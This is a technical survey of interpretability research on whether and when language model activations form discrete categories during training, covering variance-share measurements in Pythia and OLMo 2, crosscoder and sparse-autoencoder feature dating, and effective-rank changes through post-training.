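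For larger categories the floor is only a conjecture, and Abrahao expects it to be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for categories of about 500 tokens, so his measurements are more useful there. For each category, he estimated how much the context helps to choose among its tokens. The averages of the tokens were farther apart in categories where context helped more, and this held in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories. Total variance within a category was not consistently related to how much context helped. The theory therefore fits the middle column of the table, which holds 4 to 13% of the variance, but doesn't explain why the first column is so large.

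### Rise, fall and partial recovery in Pythia

To follow the shares through pretraining, Abrahao formed categories once, from the final checkpoint, and applied them to all the earlier ones. Through step 16 the between-category share stayed at about 0.03, its value in the untrained model. After the jump between steps 32 and 64, it reached its peak of 0.15 to 0.21 by step 512 at the latest. Then it fell to between 0.057 and 0.065, reaching its lowest point somewhere between steps 4,000 and 32,000, depending on model size. (Abrahao writes that this happens "by mid-training", meaning partway through pretraining and not the separate stage of that name.)

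The share then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. In Pythia 160M, for example, it went from 0.065 at step 4,000 to 0.114 at the end. It rose by a factor of only 1.12 in the 6.9B model and kept falling in the 1B model, to 0.046. Abrahao has no explanation for the 1B result. He left out Pythia 2.8B after finding that eight files he had loaded as separate checkpoints all contained the final model.

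The share of variance between categories can fall even if the categories haven't moved closer together. The share is B/(B + W), where B is the variance between categories and W is the remaining variance. If B stays fixed, the share drops from 0.18 to 0.06 when W grows 3.4-fold. Over the same period, the within-token share rose from a low of 0.66–0.68 to more than 0.83, which is consistent with the models beginning to represent much more about each context. Reporting B and W separately, after correcting for the overall size of the activations, would show whether the categories moved.

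The late recovery may be an artifact of the clustering. The algorithm chooses categories that fit the final checkpoint well, so checkpoints near the end should fit them better than distant ones, and the rise could reflect growing similarity to the final model. Abrahao's second experiment used parts of speech, which can test this because linguists define them without looking at activations.

### A test with criteria set in advance

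Abrahao wrote down four criteria for OLMo 2 1B before extracting activations from any of its trained checkpoints, and then measured 14 checkpoints.

| Criterion | Measurement | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The between-category share is higher at 1 billion tokens than at the start or at 21 to 42 billion | 0.002 at the start, 0.201 at 1 billion, 0.090 at 21 to 42 billion | Yes |
| It reaches a minimum and then partly recovers | 0.083 at 21 billion, 0.124 at 1.3 trillion, 0.108 at 4 trillion | Yes |
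| The within-token share dips early and grows again | 0.988 at the start, 0.725 at the dip, 0.803 later | Yes |
| Spread relative to squared distance ends at least 1.3 times its early minimum | 3.33 at the minimum, 4.05 at the end, a ratio of 1.2 | No |

The change went in the predicted direction, but its size did not meet the criterion. With parts of speech as the categories, the share peaked at 0.128, fell to 0.050 and recovered to 0.084, so the recovery in OLMo 2 is not just a product of the clustering algorithm. The timing also clearly agrees with Pythia, as the lowest point came at 21 billion tokens, within Pythia's range of 8 to 67 billion.

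The test could not confirm when the first rise happened, because OLMo 2 1B has no public checkpoint between the start of training and step 300. There is also a wide gap between 1 and 21 billion tokens. The developers' second run has more early checkpoints and could fill much of that gap. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports three phases in the overall geometry of Pythia and OLMo 2 activations, but its measures, such as effective rank, do not involve categories.

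Abrahao also measured the model after mid-training and found that the share had fallen from 0.108 to 0.104. He takes this as a first sign that the falling learning rate reduces category structure. The change is very small, it was measured in only one model, and the share had already been declining since 1.3 trillion tokens. The training data changed at the same time, so even a reliable difference would not show that the learning rate was the cause.

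### Agreement with human categories

While Abrahao's categories come from the model or from grammar, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses categories that people recognise, such as birds, furniture and clothing. Its 1,049 items in 34 categories come from three psychology studies from the 1970s. Participants also rated how typical each item was of its category, and rated a robin as a more typical bird than a bat, for example.

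Shani and colleagues put each item into the sentence "This is a {word}." and recorded its activation at every layer. A clustering algorithm then sorted the items into as many groups as people use. To compare the two groupings they used adjusted mutual information, which in its usual form is

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (H − E[I])

where I is the information that one grouping gives about the other, E[I] is the amount expected by chance, and H is the average entropy of the two groupings. A score of 1 means that the groupings are identical, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce.

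Shani and colleagues applied this to 57 checkpoints of the first-generation OLMo-7B, from about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion training tokens. Agreement was near zero at the first checkpoint and reached about 0.45 by step 100,000, roughly 80% of its final level. They describe this point as 10% of training, although step 100,000 is 18% of the way to the last checkpoint. Agreement then rose slowly, and the highest-scoring layer moved from layer 29 to 23. They interpret this move as semantic processing shifting from deep layers towards the middle of the network.

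The shift in which layer scores highest is less certain than the rise in the score. If several neighbouring layers score almost equally, a small fluctuation can change which one is highest, and Shani and colleagues report considerable noise from checkpoint to checkpoint. They base the overall pattern on six widely spaced checkpoints. The scores of all layers at each checkpoint would show whether the middle layers improved, the deep layers got worse, or the peak was flat.

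A high score is also weak evidence of gaps between categories, since the algorithm may put all the birds in one group even if some activations lie halfway between birds and mammals. The categories do not require a large model. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give every word one fixed vector, scored about as well as current language models. That fits the theory that word co-occurrence is enough to organise related words.

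The typicality ratings come closer to testing whether models represent degrees of category membership. In most of the roughly 40 finished models, the similarity between an item's vector and the vector for its category name correlated weakly (below 0.2) with human ratings. A model could still represent how typical a robin is in a direction that hardly affects its similarity to the word "bird", so the low correlations are at most weak evidence that models represent membership without degrees. Training a probe to predict the ratings would test this more directly.

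### Earlier categories, later categories

At 4 billion tokens, OLMo-7B showed almost no agreement with human categories, but in Pythia the between-category share of variance had already peaked by about 1 billion. The two results concern different kinds of category. Abrahao's ten groups correspond partly to parts of speech, so a model can separate them once it can roughly predict what kind of word comes next. Nearly all of the human categories used by Shani and colleagues consist of nouns. A model that separates nouns from verbs but not birds from furniture would have a high between-category share and still show almost no agreement with the human categories.

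*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) studies the vectors that enter the first layer, one for each token, at 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. It compares distances between word vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are. In Pythia, the correlation with one set of ratings had roughly settled by step 10,000, or 21 billion tokens, which falls between the two dates above. The vectors kept changing afterwards, and the largest changes brought rare words closer to their own inflected forms. These vectors are the same in every context, so they cannot show whether activations in running text form clusters.

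Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, approached timing from the training objective. At 19 checkpoints of Pythia 410M and 1B, they fitted probes for 12 properties, including part of speech, named entities and word frequency. The probe's weights span a small subspace of activation space. They then computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, which shows the direction of change that would affect the prediction most, and measured how much of it lay in that subspace:

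π = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient at one token and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. They define Concept Energy as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of π to its expected value for a random subspace of the same size, minus the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. A value of 1 means that this ratio is twice as large for the real concept's subspace as for the random-label probe's.

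In the first 32 steps, Concept Energy was near zero for most properties. The proportion of positive measurements rose most between steps 32 and 64, the same interval in which Abrahao found the jump in between-category share. Two quite different measurements therefore place the start of category learning in the same short window, although both studies used checkpoints at doubling intervals, so the match is only as precise as that spacing. For grammatical and semantic classes, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 and then declined, while probes usually still detected the concept as well as before.

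A decline in Concept Energy is indirect evidence about clustering. For a choice between two outcomes, the derivative of −log p with respect to the log-odds has size 1 − p, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Concept Energy could therefore decline because activations have moved away from the boundary between two classes, as they would if the concept became more discrete. It could also decline because other concepts now account for more of the loss. Measuring where activations fall along the line between class averages at the same checkpoints would distinguish these explanations.

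Wang and colleagues also found that the first peak in Concept Energy comes before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of 12 properties in the 410M model and 9 of 12 in the 1B model. This order depends on how the timing of Concept Energy is defined, because the point by which half of it has accumulated comes before the steepest rise for only 4 of 12 properties in each model.

| What changes | Model | When, in tokens |
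|---|---|---|
| Between-category share rises (Abrahao) | Pythia | 67 to 134 million |
| Between-category share peaks (Abrahao) | Pythia | 0.13 to 1.1 billion |
| Concept Energy peaks for most classes (Wang and colleagues) | Pythia 410M and 1B | 0.13 to 2.1 billion |
| Between-category share is lowest (Abrahao) | Pythia | 8 to 67 billion |
| Word vectors settle into agreement with human similarity ratings (Papadimitriou and Prince) | Pythia 12B | by 21 billion |
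| Agreement with human noun categories reaches about 80% of its final level (Shani and colleagues) | OLMo-7B | by about 450 billion |

These dates are compatible with a single sequence in which broad grammatical classes separate first and finer classes of meaning separate later. Shani and colleagues studied a different model from the others, so running their test on Pythia's early checkpoints would give a fairer comparison. The OLMo checkpoints used to track activation plateaus start too late to show where the plateaus fall in this sequence.

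### A disagreement about the end of training

Studies disagree about whether classes become tighter in larger models mostly because Wu and Papyan's measure includes an extra factor. Computing Abrahao's three shares on Wu and Papyan's 230 models would show how much of the disagreement remains. A second disagreement, about what happens to category structure late in training, is harder to explain by differences in measurement.

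Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages in which every input has exactly one correct answer. In the simplest language, the input might describe an object as dark red and a small circle, and the answer is the single token for "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight answers. The answer tokens don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

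After 30 passes over the data, inputs that shared a colour or shape had similar activations. After 10,000 passes, this similarity had weakened, and the activations had moved towards eight clusters equally far from one another, as in an image classifier. The similarity rose and then declined both in a language with a simple sentence pattern and in one with nested phrases, though the narrowest models kept more of it in the nested language.

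Zhao and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a much simpler network that adds up one vector for each input word and rescales the sum to a fixed length. Red circles and red squares share the vectors for shades of red, so an update for one also moves the other, which pulls related inputs together at first. Later, moving the eight answers as far apart as possible reduces the training loss. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the first update moves the activations towards the similarity structure and the best possible solution has equal distances.

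In these languages, the categories of colour and shape become less distinct while the individual answers become more discrete. In Pythia and OLMo 2, the share of variance between categories falls and then partly recovers, and most variance remains within a token. The results differ partly because Zhao and colleagues compared patterns of similarity while Abrahao measured shares of variance, but the direction of change late in training also differs.

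The training conditions could account for this. The simplest artificial language has only 800 examples, which the model trains on thousands of times and can learn perfectly. Language models train on most of their text once or a few times, and many contexts allow several continuations. Zhao and colleagues say that training on fresh data is likely to change the outcome, but leave testing this to future work. Their result therefore does not imply that categories will dissolve in ordinary pretraining. An informative experiment would be to train a model on one of their languages with a constant supply of new examples, and then add inputs with several possible answers. If the categories persisted with fresh data alone, repetition probably caused their decline. If they persisted only when several answers were possible, the uncertainty of language would better explain their partial return in Pythia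 and OLMo 2.

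## Dictionaries of features fitted across checkpoints

Unlike measurements of the spread between categories, a dictionary of features doesn't need a researcher or a clustering algorithm to supply the categories first. It splits each activation into a few directions, and researchers work out what each direction represents by reading the texts in which it is active. One dictionary fitted across many checkpoints can show when thousands of features appear during training. Each feature is inactive on most tokens, so these studies seem to describe on/off features, but the method itself might produce that pattern.

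### How a crosscoder dates a feature

A sparse autoencoder computes a strength for every feature and rebuilds the activation x from the active ones:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column dᵢ of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily.

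Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints number their features differently, so a researcher would have to match them afterwards. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, proposed the crosscoder in 2024 for comparing the layers of one model. Applied to checkpoints c, it becomes

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

with the loss

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ,c‖

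For each token, the crosscoder takes the activations from all checkpoints and computes one strength per feature, which all checkpoints share. Each checkpoint has its own direction for each feature. If a checkpoint doesn't represent a feature, a non-zero direction would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The length of feature i's direction at checkpoint c, called the decoder norm and written ‖dᵢ,c‖, therefore shows when the feature appears and disappears.

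The penalty biases that date. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, and checkpoint c really contains a component of length a along its direction. With the strengths held fixed, the crosscoder chooses the length d that minimises (a − d)² + λd, which is

d = a − λ/2, or 0 if a is less than λ/2

If λ is 0.4 and a grows evenly from 0 to 1 during training, d stays at zero for the first fifth of the run. The crosscoder therefore detects the feature too late and makes its smooth start look like a threshold. Newer versions use a penalty that levels off for strong features, but they still set weak ones to zero.

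He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that the overall height of a feature's curve is arbitrary. Doubling a feature's strengths and halving the lengths of its direction vectors leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so only the curve's shape over training is meaningful.

### Most features form around step 1,000

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind. It trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 features on a middle layer of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, using 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Some features existed in the untrained network and mostly faded later. The rest began to form at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Some of these grew abruptly and others gradually, and they reached their greatest length at very different times.

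Most of the new features lasted and were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. For comparison, a feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. Ge and colleagues also compared the decoder norm with the error of linear probes trained to detect whether a feature was active. Probe error was lower at checkpoints where the feature's decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87.

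Complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that unites varied contexts. The correlation between rating and peak time was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. The order was clearer for specific types of features in Pythia 6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a repeated sequence arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

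The first signs of categories in Pythia appear before step 1,000, since Abrahao's between-category share rises between steps 32 and 64. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model spends this early period learning how often tokens and token pairs occur. These frequencies could be enough to separate broad word classes, because tokens of one class tend to precede similar tokens. Wang and colleagues found that Concept Energy for token and token-pair frequencies rose from step 16, earlier than for most other properties. In Pythia 1B it rose again later for token frequency, so the model does not finish learning these statistics before features form.

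The timing also fits the fall in the between-category share after step 512, because thousands of new features that record details of the context would add variance within categories. But the two studies used different layers, and nobody has yet measured how much of the added variance comes from the new features.

Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions before around step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions afterwards. A study by He and colleagues fitted a dictionary to Pythia's output vectors, the weights that turn the final activation into token probabilities, and found that these changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. The learning rate stops rising at step 1,430, which could explain why both changes happen at about the same time.

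Their experiment with four models of 31 million parameters is evidence against that explanation, at least for the output vectors. Halving the warm-up period did not change the checkpoint at which a feature typically peaked. Raising the learning rate of the output vectors made the typical peak earlier, from step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate to step 64 at the normal rate and step 32 at four times the normal rate. When a feature peaks therefore depends partly on training settings. A similar experiment on activations would show whether the turn at step 1,000 also depends on them.

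The choice of checkpoints also matters. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia 1B, 24% of features peaked early and decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. Ge and colleagues got nearly the same pattern after removing every other checkpoint, but the remaining ones still covered the start of training.

### From word endings to grammar

A long direction shows that a feature helps to rebuild the activation, but the model may not use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore dated features by their effect on a task. The model has to choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The octopi", where "have" is correct and "has" is wrong. Let m be log p(wrong) − log p(correct). A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when its strength is set to zero:

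IEᵢ = m(with fᵢ = 0) − m

A positive value means that the feature helps the model choose correctly. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients and compared checkpoints by the relative indirect effect:

RelIEᵢ,c = |IEᵢ,c| / Σ_c′ |IEᵢ,c′|

Crosscoders with 16,384 features were trained on a middle layer of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual model BLOOM 1B, using two or three checkpoints at a time. Pythia's accuracy on the task rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The table gives the relative indirect effect of five Pythia features at three checkpoints.

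| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the most influential features detected particular tokens and word endings, and later in training they detected grammatical classes. This change continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off by then. In BLOOM, features also changed with little change in accuracy. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to share more of their ten most influential agreement features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

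The decoder norm can be a poor guide to how much a model uses a feature. Bayazit and colleagues removed influential features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. For one agreement task in Pythia, the ratio of damage between the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens correlated at 0.93 with the relative indirect effect but only 0.32 with the relative decoder norm. The high correlation with the indirect effect is unsurprising, since the indirect effect estimates the same damage. The low correlation with the decoder norm shows that a feature can have an equally large norm at two checkpoints and matter much more at one of them. The decoder norm did better in most other comparisons, with correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.98.

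Relative indirect effects use absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and harms at another looks like one that helps at both. They also depend on the model's output vectors, which lag behind its activations early in training. He and colleagues found that at step 512 of Pythia 6.9B, a probe could read the subject's number from the final activation almost perfectly, while the model's own choice of verb was at chance. The 1-billion-token checkpoint in the table is also at about step 512, so a feature with no effect there may already exist in the activations without the output vectors using it yet.

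The dictionary also captures less of the later model. Replacing Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. The comparison could therefore be missing features that appear late in training.

### Directions that keep moving

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Wang and colleagues used a series of ordinary autoencoders instead of a crosscoder. They trained the first on the first checkpoint of Pythia 410M, then started each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one. Each later autoencoder needed less than a twentieth of the usual training, and features kept the same numbers across checkpoints.

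They separated features that respond to a single token from features that respond to related words. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint and followed the same tokens back through training:

M(t) = average cosine similarity among the 25 activations − average among random activations

For single-token features, M was usually high from the start, as expected, because even an untrained network gives the same word similar activations. For features that respond to related words, M started low, rose gradually and levelled off. This is evidence that activations within such groups become more similar over pretraining, though choosing the tokens at the final checkpoint biases M towards rising near the end. M provides little evidence about gaps between groups, because the 25 strongest cases exclude the weak and ambiguous ones that might lie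 there.

Feature directions kept rotating after the features' meanings had settled. Xu and colleagues call a feature formed once it responds to the same kind of text at every later checkpoint, and they found that the directions of formed features still drifted. Some of this drift could come from repeatedly retraining the autoencoder, but Ge and colleagues also found gradual rotation after step 1,000 using a crosscoder, which does not initialize one dictionary from another.

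Drift alone does not make a representation more or less discrete. If all activations rotate together, the distances and any gaps between them stay the same. But drift makes a dictionary fitted at one checkpoint work less well at another.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, tracked features across the training of Pythia 12B. They collected activations for about 26,000 exam questions and trained an autoencoder with 512 features on those from the final checkpoint only, allowing one active feature per question. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers kept those whose labels were reliable. They then counted how many of these features became active at each of 25 checkpoints.

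| Training steps | Change in the share of features that are active |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | stays below 3% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | up 19.4 percentage points |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | up 17.5 points |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | down 31.8 points |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | up 55.9 points |
| 143,000 | above 99% |

Sawmya and colleagues describe thresholds at which subjects such as history and chemistry emerge, but drift could also explain these thresholds. A feature might exist at step 20,000 but point in a different direction from its final one, so the final dictionary would miss it. Drift fits the sharp fall and recovery between steps 20,000 and 40,000 better than the idea that the model forgot a third of its subjects and relearned them. Sawmya and colleagues also mention a reorganisation of features as a possible cause.

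Allowing only one active feature per question makes sudden changes more likely. If the average activation shifts, many questions can switch to the same feature at once, and the other features stop activating. Refitting the dictionary at each checkpoint, or using a crosscoder, would show how much of each jump remains.

The same doubts apply to their threshold in model size. After a rotation to align each model with the 12B model, fewer than 5% of the features were active in Pythia 160M and about 95% in Pythia 410M. But Ge and colleagues found many interpretable features in Pythia 160M, so it may still have features for the exam subjects, even though the result shows that it doesn't arrange those subjects as the 12B model does.

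### How much the strengths matter

Quirke and colleagues found that restricting features to binary strengths made predictions worse in SmolLM2-135M, so the model's features are not purely on or off. They trained the binary dictionaries from scratch, so the directions could adapt to the restriction. Most of their comparisons used transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. With either kind of dictionary in place, the plotted increases in loss are a few per cent.

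Feature strengths mattered less for recognising concepts. On a test that classifies texts from a few features, the binary version after fine-tuning scored higher at three of four layers (67.8 against 60.4 at layer 9, for example) and lower at the first layer (64.0 against 69.1). Knowing that a feature is active may be enough to identify a concept, even though reconstructing the activation takes more information.

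A concept can be present even when its dictionary feature is inactive. One binary feature activated on "search", "looking" and "quest", and its label got a perfect score on the automatic test, but the feature was inactive on several other occurrences of the same words. Another feature may have covered those cases. If so, the first feature's clean on/off pattern comes partly from the dictionary.

Quirke and colleagues studied finished base models. Training binary and ordinary dictionaries of equal size at several Pythia checkpoints would show whether the gap between them narrows during pretraining, as it should if features become closer to on/off.

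### Separate features from continuous data

Smith's warning that a sparse autoencoder can create crisp categories of its own applies to all these studies. A small calculation shows how far the effect can go. Suppose activations fill a circle of radius 1 evenly, and a dictionary has seven evenly spaced directions but may use only one at a time. Each feature is active on an arc of 51°. Its strength is cos δ, where δ is the angle between the activation and the feature's direction, so the strength falls from 1 at the centre of the arc to 0.90 at the edge. With a = π/7, the share of variance that the dictionary misses is

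½ − sin(2a)/(4a) = 0.064

If every active feature has the same fixed strength instead, the share becomes

1 − (sin a / a)² = 0.065

The circle has no gaps, and 19% of the activations lie within 5° of a boundary between two features. A researcher would still find seven features, each either inactive or close to full strength, and could make them binary with almost no loss. So passing the binary test isn't evidence of a gap in the data.

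*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested trained autoencoders on artificial data that combined smooth shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. How the autoencoders represented a shape depended on how many features could be active at once. With an intermediate number, a small group of features served as coordinates for the whole shape. With fewer, the autoencoder broke the shape into pieces, and with more, it spread the shape over many redundant features.

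The same paper examined five kinds of autoencoder at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. None described a concept with a compact group of coordinates. For historical years, features responded most strongly to part of the range and overlapped smoothly. Some responded to the final digit, so they became active every ten years. For weekdays, different features covered different days. These weekday features would appear whether the days were seven separate states or positions on a filled ring, so they cannot settle the disagreement about the week.

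A dictionary can also split one concept into several features that are active at different times in training. Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long passages of repeated text, each of which appeared and disappeared abruptly during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries contained more such features, although almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. The model represented something similar throughout, so the abrupt changes came from how the dictionary divided the concept. This splitting was rare and mostly affected features that are active on many tokens, but it is a reason to check whether another feature replaces one that vanishes.

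These results weaken the case for discreteness, but they don't show that concepts are continuous. They also don't undermine the findings about the broad order in which features start to matter during training. An autoencoder might cut a continuum into arbitrary pieces, but that would not by itself make features for prepositions matter later than features for word endings.

### Regions instead of directions

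Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activations by where they lie. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, treats activation space as a collection of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. An activation in cloud k is

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the cloud's centre, W_k holds ten directions in which the cloud mainly varies, z gives the position along them, and ε is noise. This allows for both kinds of representation, since concepts can differ by region and vary continuously within one.

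Some of the regions fitted to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B were narrow, such as one centred on the word "National", and others covered a theme such as films. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, but most of Llama's were still broad at 32,000, the largest number fitted. Neighbouring regions often covered different parts of a wider subject, such as emotions. In most settings, moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model better than using a sparse autoencoder's features.

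The method still imposes a division, because the researcher chooses the number of regions and a clustering algorithm sets their starting points. Confident assignment to a region also doesn't show that a gap separates it from other regions. If two equally common regions differ along one line, each with standard deviation σ, the density of activations dips between their centres only when the centres are more than 2σ apart. At exactly 2σ there is no dip, but the method still assigns an activation at either centre to its own region with 88% probability.

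One advantage of a mixture over a dictionary is that it estimates how common activations are at every point. A researcher could compare the density midway between two neighbouring regions with the density at their centres, then count real activations in the middle to check that the mixture's assumed bell shape isn't misleading. Repeating this at successive checkpoints would test occupancy at each one.

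### Why a crosscoder cannot date a gap

A crosscoder can show when a direction appears during training, within the limits set by its penalty and its checkpoints. It is unsuited to showing when a gap opens between activation values along that direction, because it computes one strength per token for all checkpoints. Suppose activations spread evenly along a direction early in training and later gather at its two ends. The crosscoder can change the direction's length or orientation between checkpoints, but it cannot give the same feature evenly spread strengths at one checkpoint and two-valued strengths at another. The change must therefore appear as reconstruction error or additional features. Newer crosscoders can switch a feature off at individual checkpoints, but this adds a cut-off and does not record how the activations are distributed.

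The directions are still useful for finding gaps. Bayazit and colleagues released their crosscoders, and the Pythia checkpoints are public. A researcher could take a feature, such as the one for plural nouns, and project the original activations onto its direction at each checkpoint, including activations from tokens that don't activate the feature. The test would need to include words between the clear cases, such as "sheep" or "committee". The researcher could then check whether a gap between singular and plural opened long after the direction appeared.

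## Studies that follow a model through several stages

Most checkpoint studies stop at the end of pretraining, so they cannot show whether mid-training or post-training makes representations more discrete. A smaller group applies the same measure to a model at several stages. These studies measure how many directions the activations use, how far apart groups of texts lie, or how well a probe can detect a concept, but none tests directly for gaps between a concept's values.

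### Effective rank and three phases of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues cover the most stages, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance in activations. If direction i holds a fraction pᵢ of the total variance,

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

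where the directions are the principal axes of the activations. Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2. If one of them holds 90% of the variance and the other 10%, the rank is 1.38, and if one holds everything, it is 1.

For pretraining, Li and colleagues took the last layer's activation at the last token of 15,000 web texts, in checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2. The training loss fell steadily, but the rank of these activations went through three phases. In the first, while the learning rate was still rising, the activations collapsed onto a few dominant directions and the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. In the second, which they call "entropy-seeking", the rank grew two- to threefold. The models' probabilities increasingly followed the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text, and this agreement peaked late in the phase. In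 the third, the "compression-seeking" phase, variance again concentrated in the leading directions and the rank fell. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came in this phase. Intermediate layers followed the same sequence, and OLMo 2 7B may have begun further rounds of expansion and compression late in pretraining.

The sequence resembles the one in Abrahao's variance shares, where the between-category share rises early, falls and partly recovers. A model that begins to represent many new details of context could show both a higher rank and a lower share. Computing the two measures on the same activations would show whether their turning points coincide.

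To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear model with the same training loss. Frequent tokens separated first, and the representation then expanded as the model became more confident about them. Rare tokens formed their own clusters later, while the rank was falling, because the model reused directions that already held most of the variance. The phase of falling rank disappeared when all tokens were equally common, or when the activations had enough dimensions for every token. This link between falling rank and cluster formation may not carry over to a transformer, because the model is linear and treats every input as unrelated to the others.

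### Rank during post-training

Li and colleagues then followed Tülu 3.1 8B, an instruct model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They reran SFT and DPO with the published recipe to get intermediate checkpoints. The effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR.

For DPO, they point out that the loss has the same form as contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Contrastive learning also raises the rank in image models. For SFT, they suggest that the model expands its representation to memorise particular instruction-answer pairs. To test this, they fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on a set of conversations. Models fine-tuned from later checkpoints were better at predicting new conversations from the same set but worse at predicting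 those from another set. This fits their suggestion, but later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in much more than rank.

RLVR made the model's answers less varied. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the DPO model with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256. Li and colleagues link this loss of variety to the fall in rank, though they describe their findings as mainly correlational. The post-training result also comes from one model, for which RLVR was the last stage. In Apertus 1.5, where DPO follows RLVR, the order of the changes could differ.

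### Why a lower rank is not greater discreteness

Effective rank alone can't show whether RLVR gathers activations into fewer, cleaner states, because it depends only on how much the activations vary in each direction, and very different arrangements can have the same variances. The table assumes that clusters are equally common and too tight for their width to matter.

| Arrangement of activations | Effective rank | Gaps? |
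|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 1 | Yes |
| Even spread along a line | 1 | No |
| Seven clusters evenly spaced around a circle | 2 | Yes |
| Evenly filled circle | 2 | No |
| Seven clusters, all equally far from one another | 6 | Yes |
| Round bell-shaped cloud in six dimensions | 6 | No |

A more discrete representation can have a higher rank. For example, if the clusters for the seven days of the week moved from a circle to positions equally far from one another, the rank would rise from two to six.

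Rank also combines all concepts in one number. In the earlier example of two tight clusters with 100 unrelated directions, the effective rank is 97. If training reduces the variance along 50 of those directions to a tenth of its original value, the rank falls to 63, but the gap between the clusters is as empty as before.

A model can stay accurate without the directions in which its activations vary most. Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from OLMo 2 7B's activations, and its accuracy on a science test barely changed, from 0.970 to 0.966. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.155, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. A gap between two values of a concept could open or close in the lower-variance directions with little effect on the rank. A direct test would project activations from the Tülu checkpoints onto the line between two category averages,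 then count how many fall near the middle before and after RLVR.

### "Concept collapse" and the mid-training of OLMo 2

Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, compared activations for words in example sentences, such as "take a run into town". They linked activations that were within a threshold distance of each other and recorded when separate groups merged as the threshold rose. They then turned this record into curves and used them to test whether two sets of activations had the same structure.

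Concept collapse here means that every word becomes equally similar to every other word. If six activations all lie at distance 1 from one another, they all merge when the threshold reaches 1. If they instead form two groups of three, with distances of 0.2 within a group and 1 between groups, four merges happen at 0.2 and the last at 1. Concept collapse therefore removes clusters, which makes the representation less discrete in the sense of occupancy. Neural collapse, by contrast, makes a representation more discrete.

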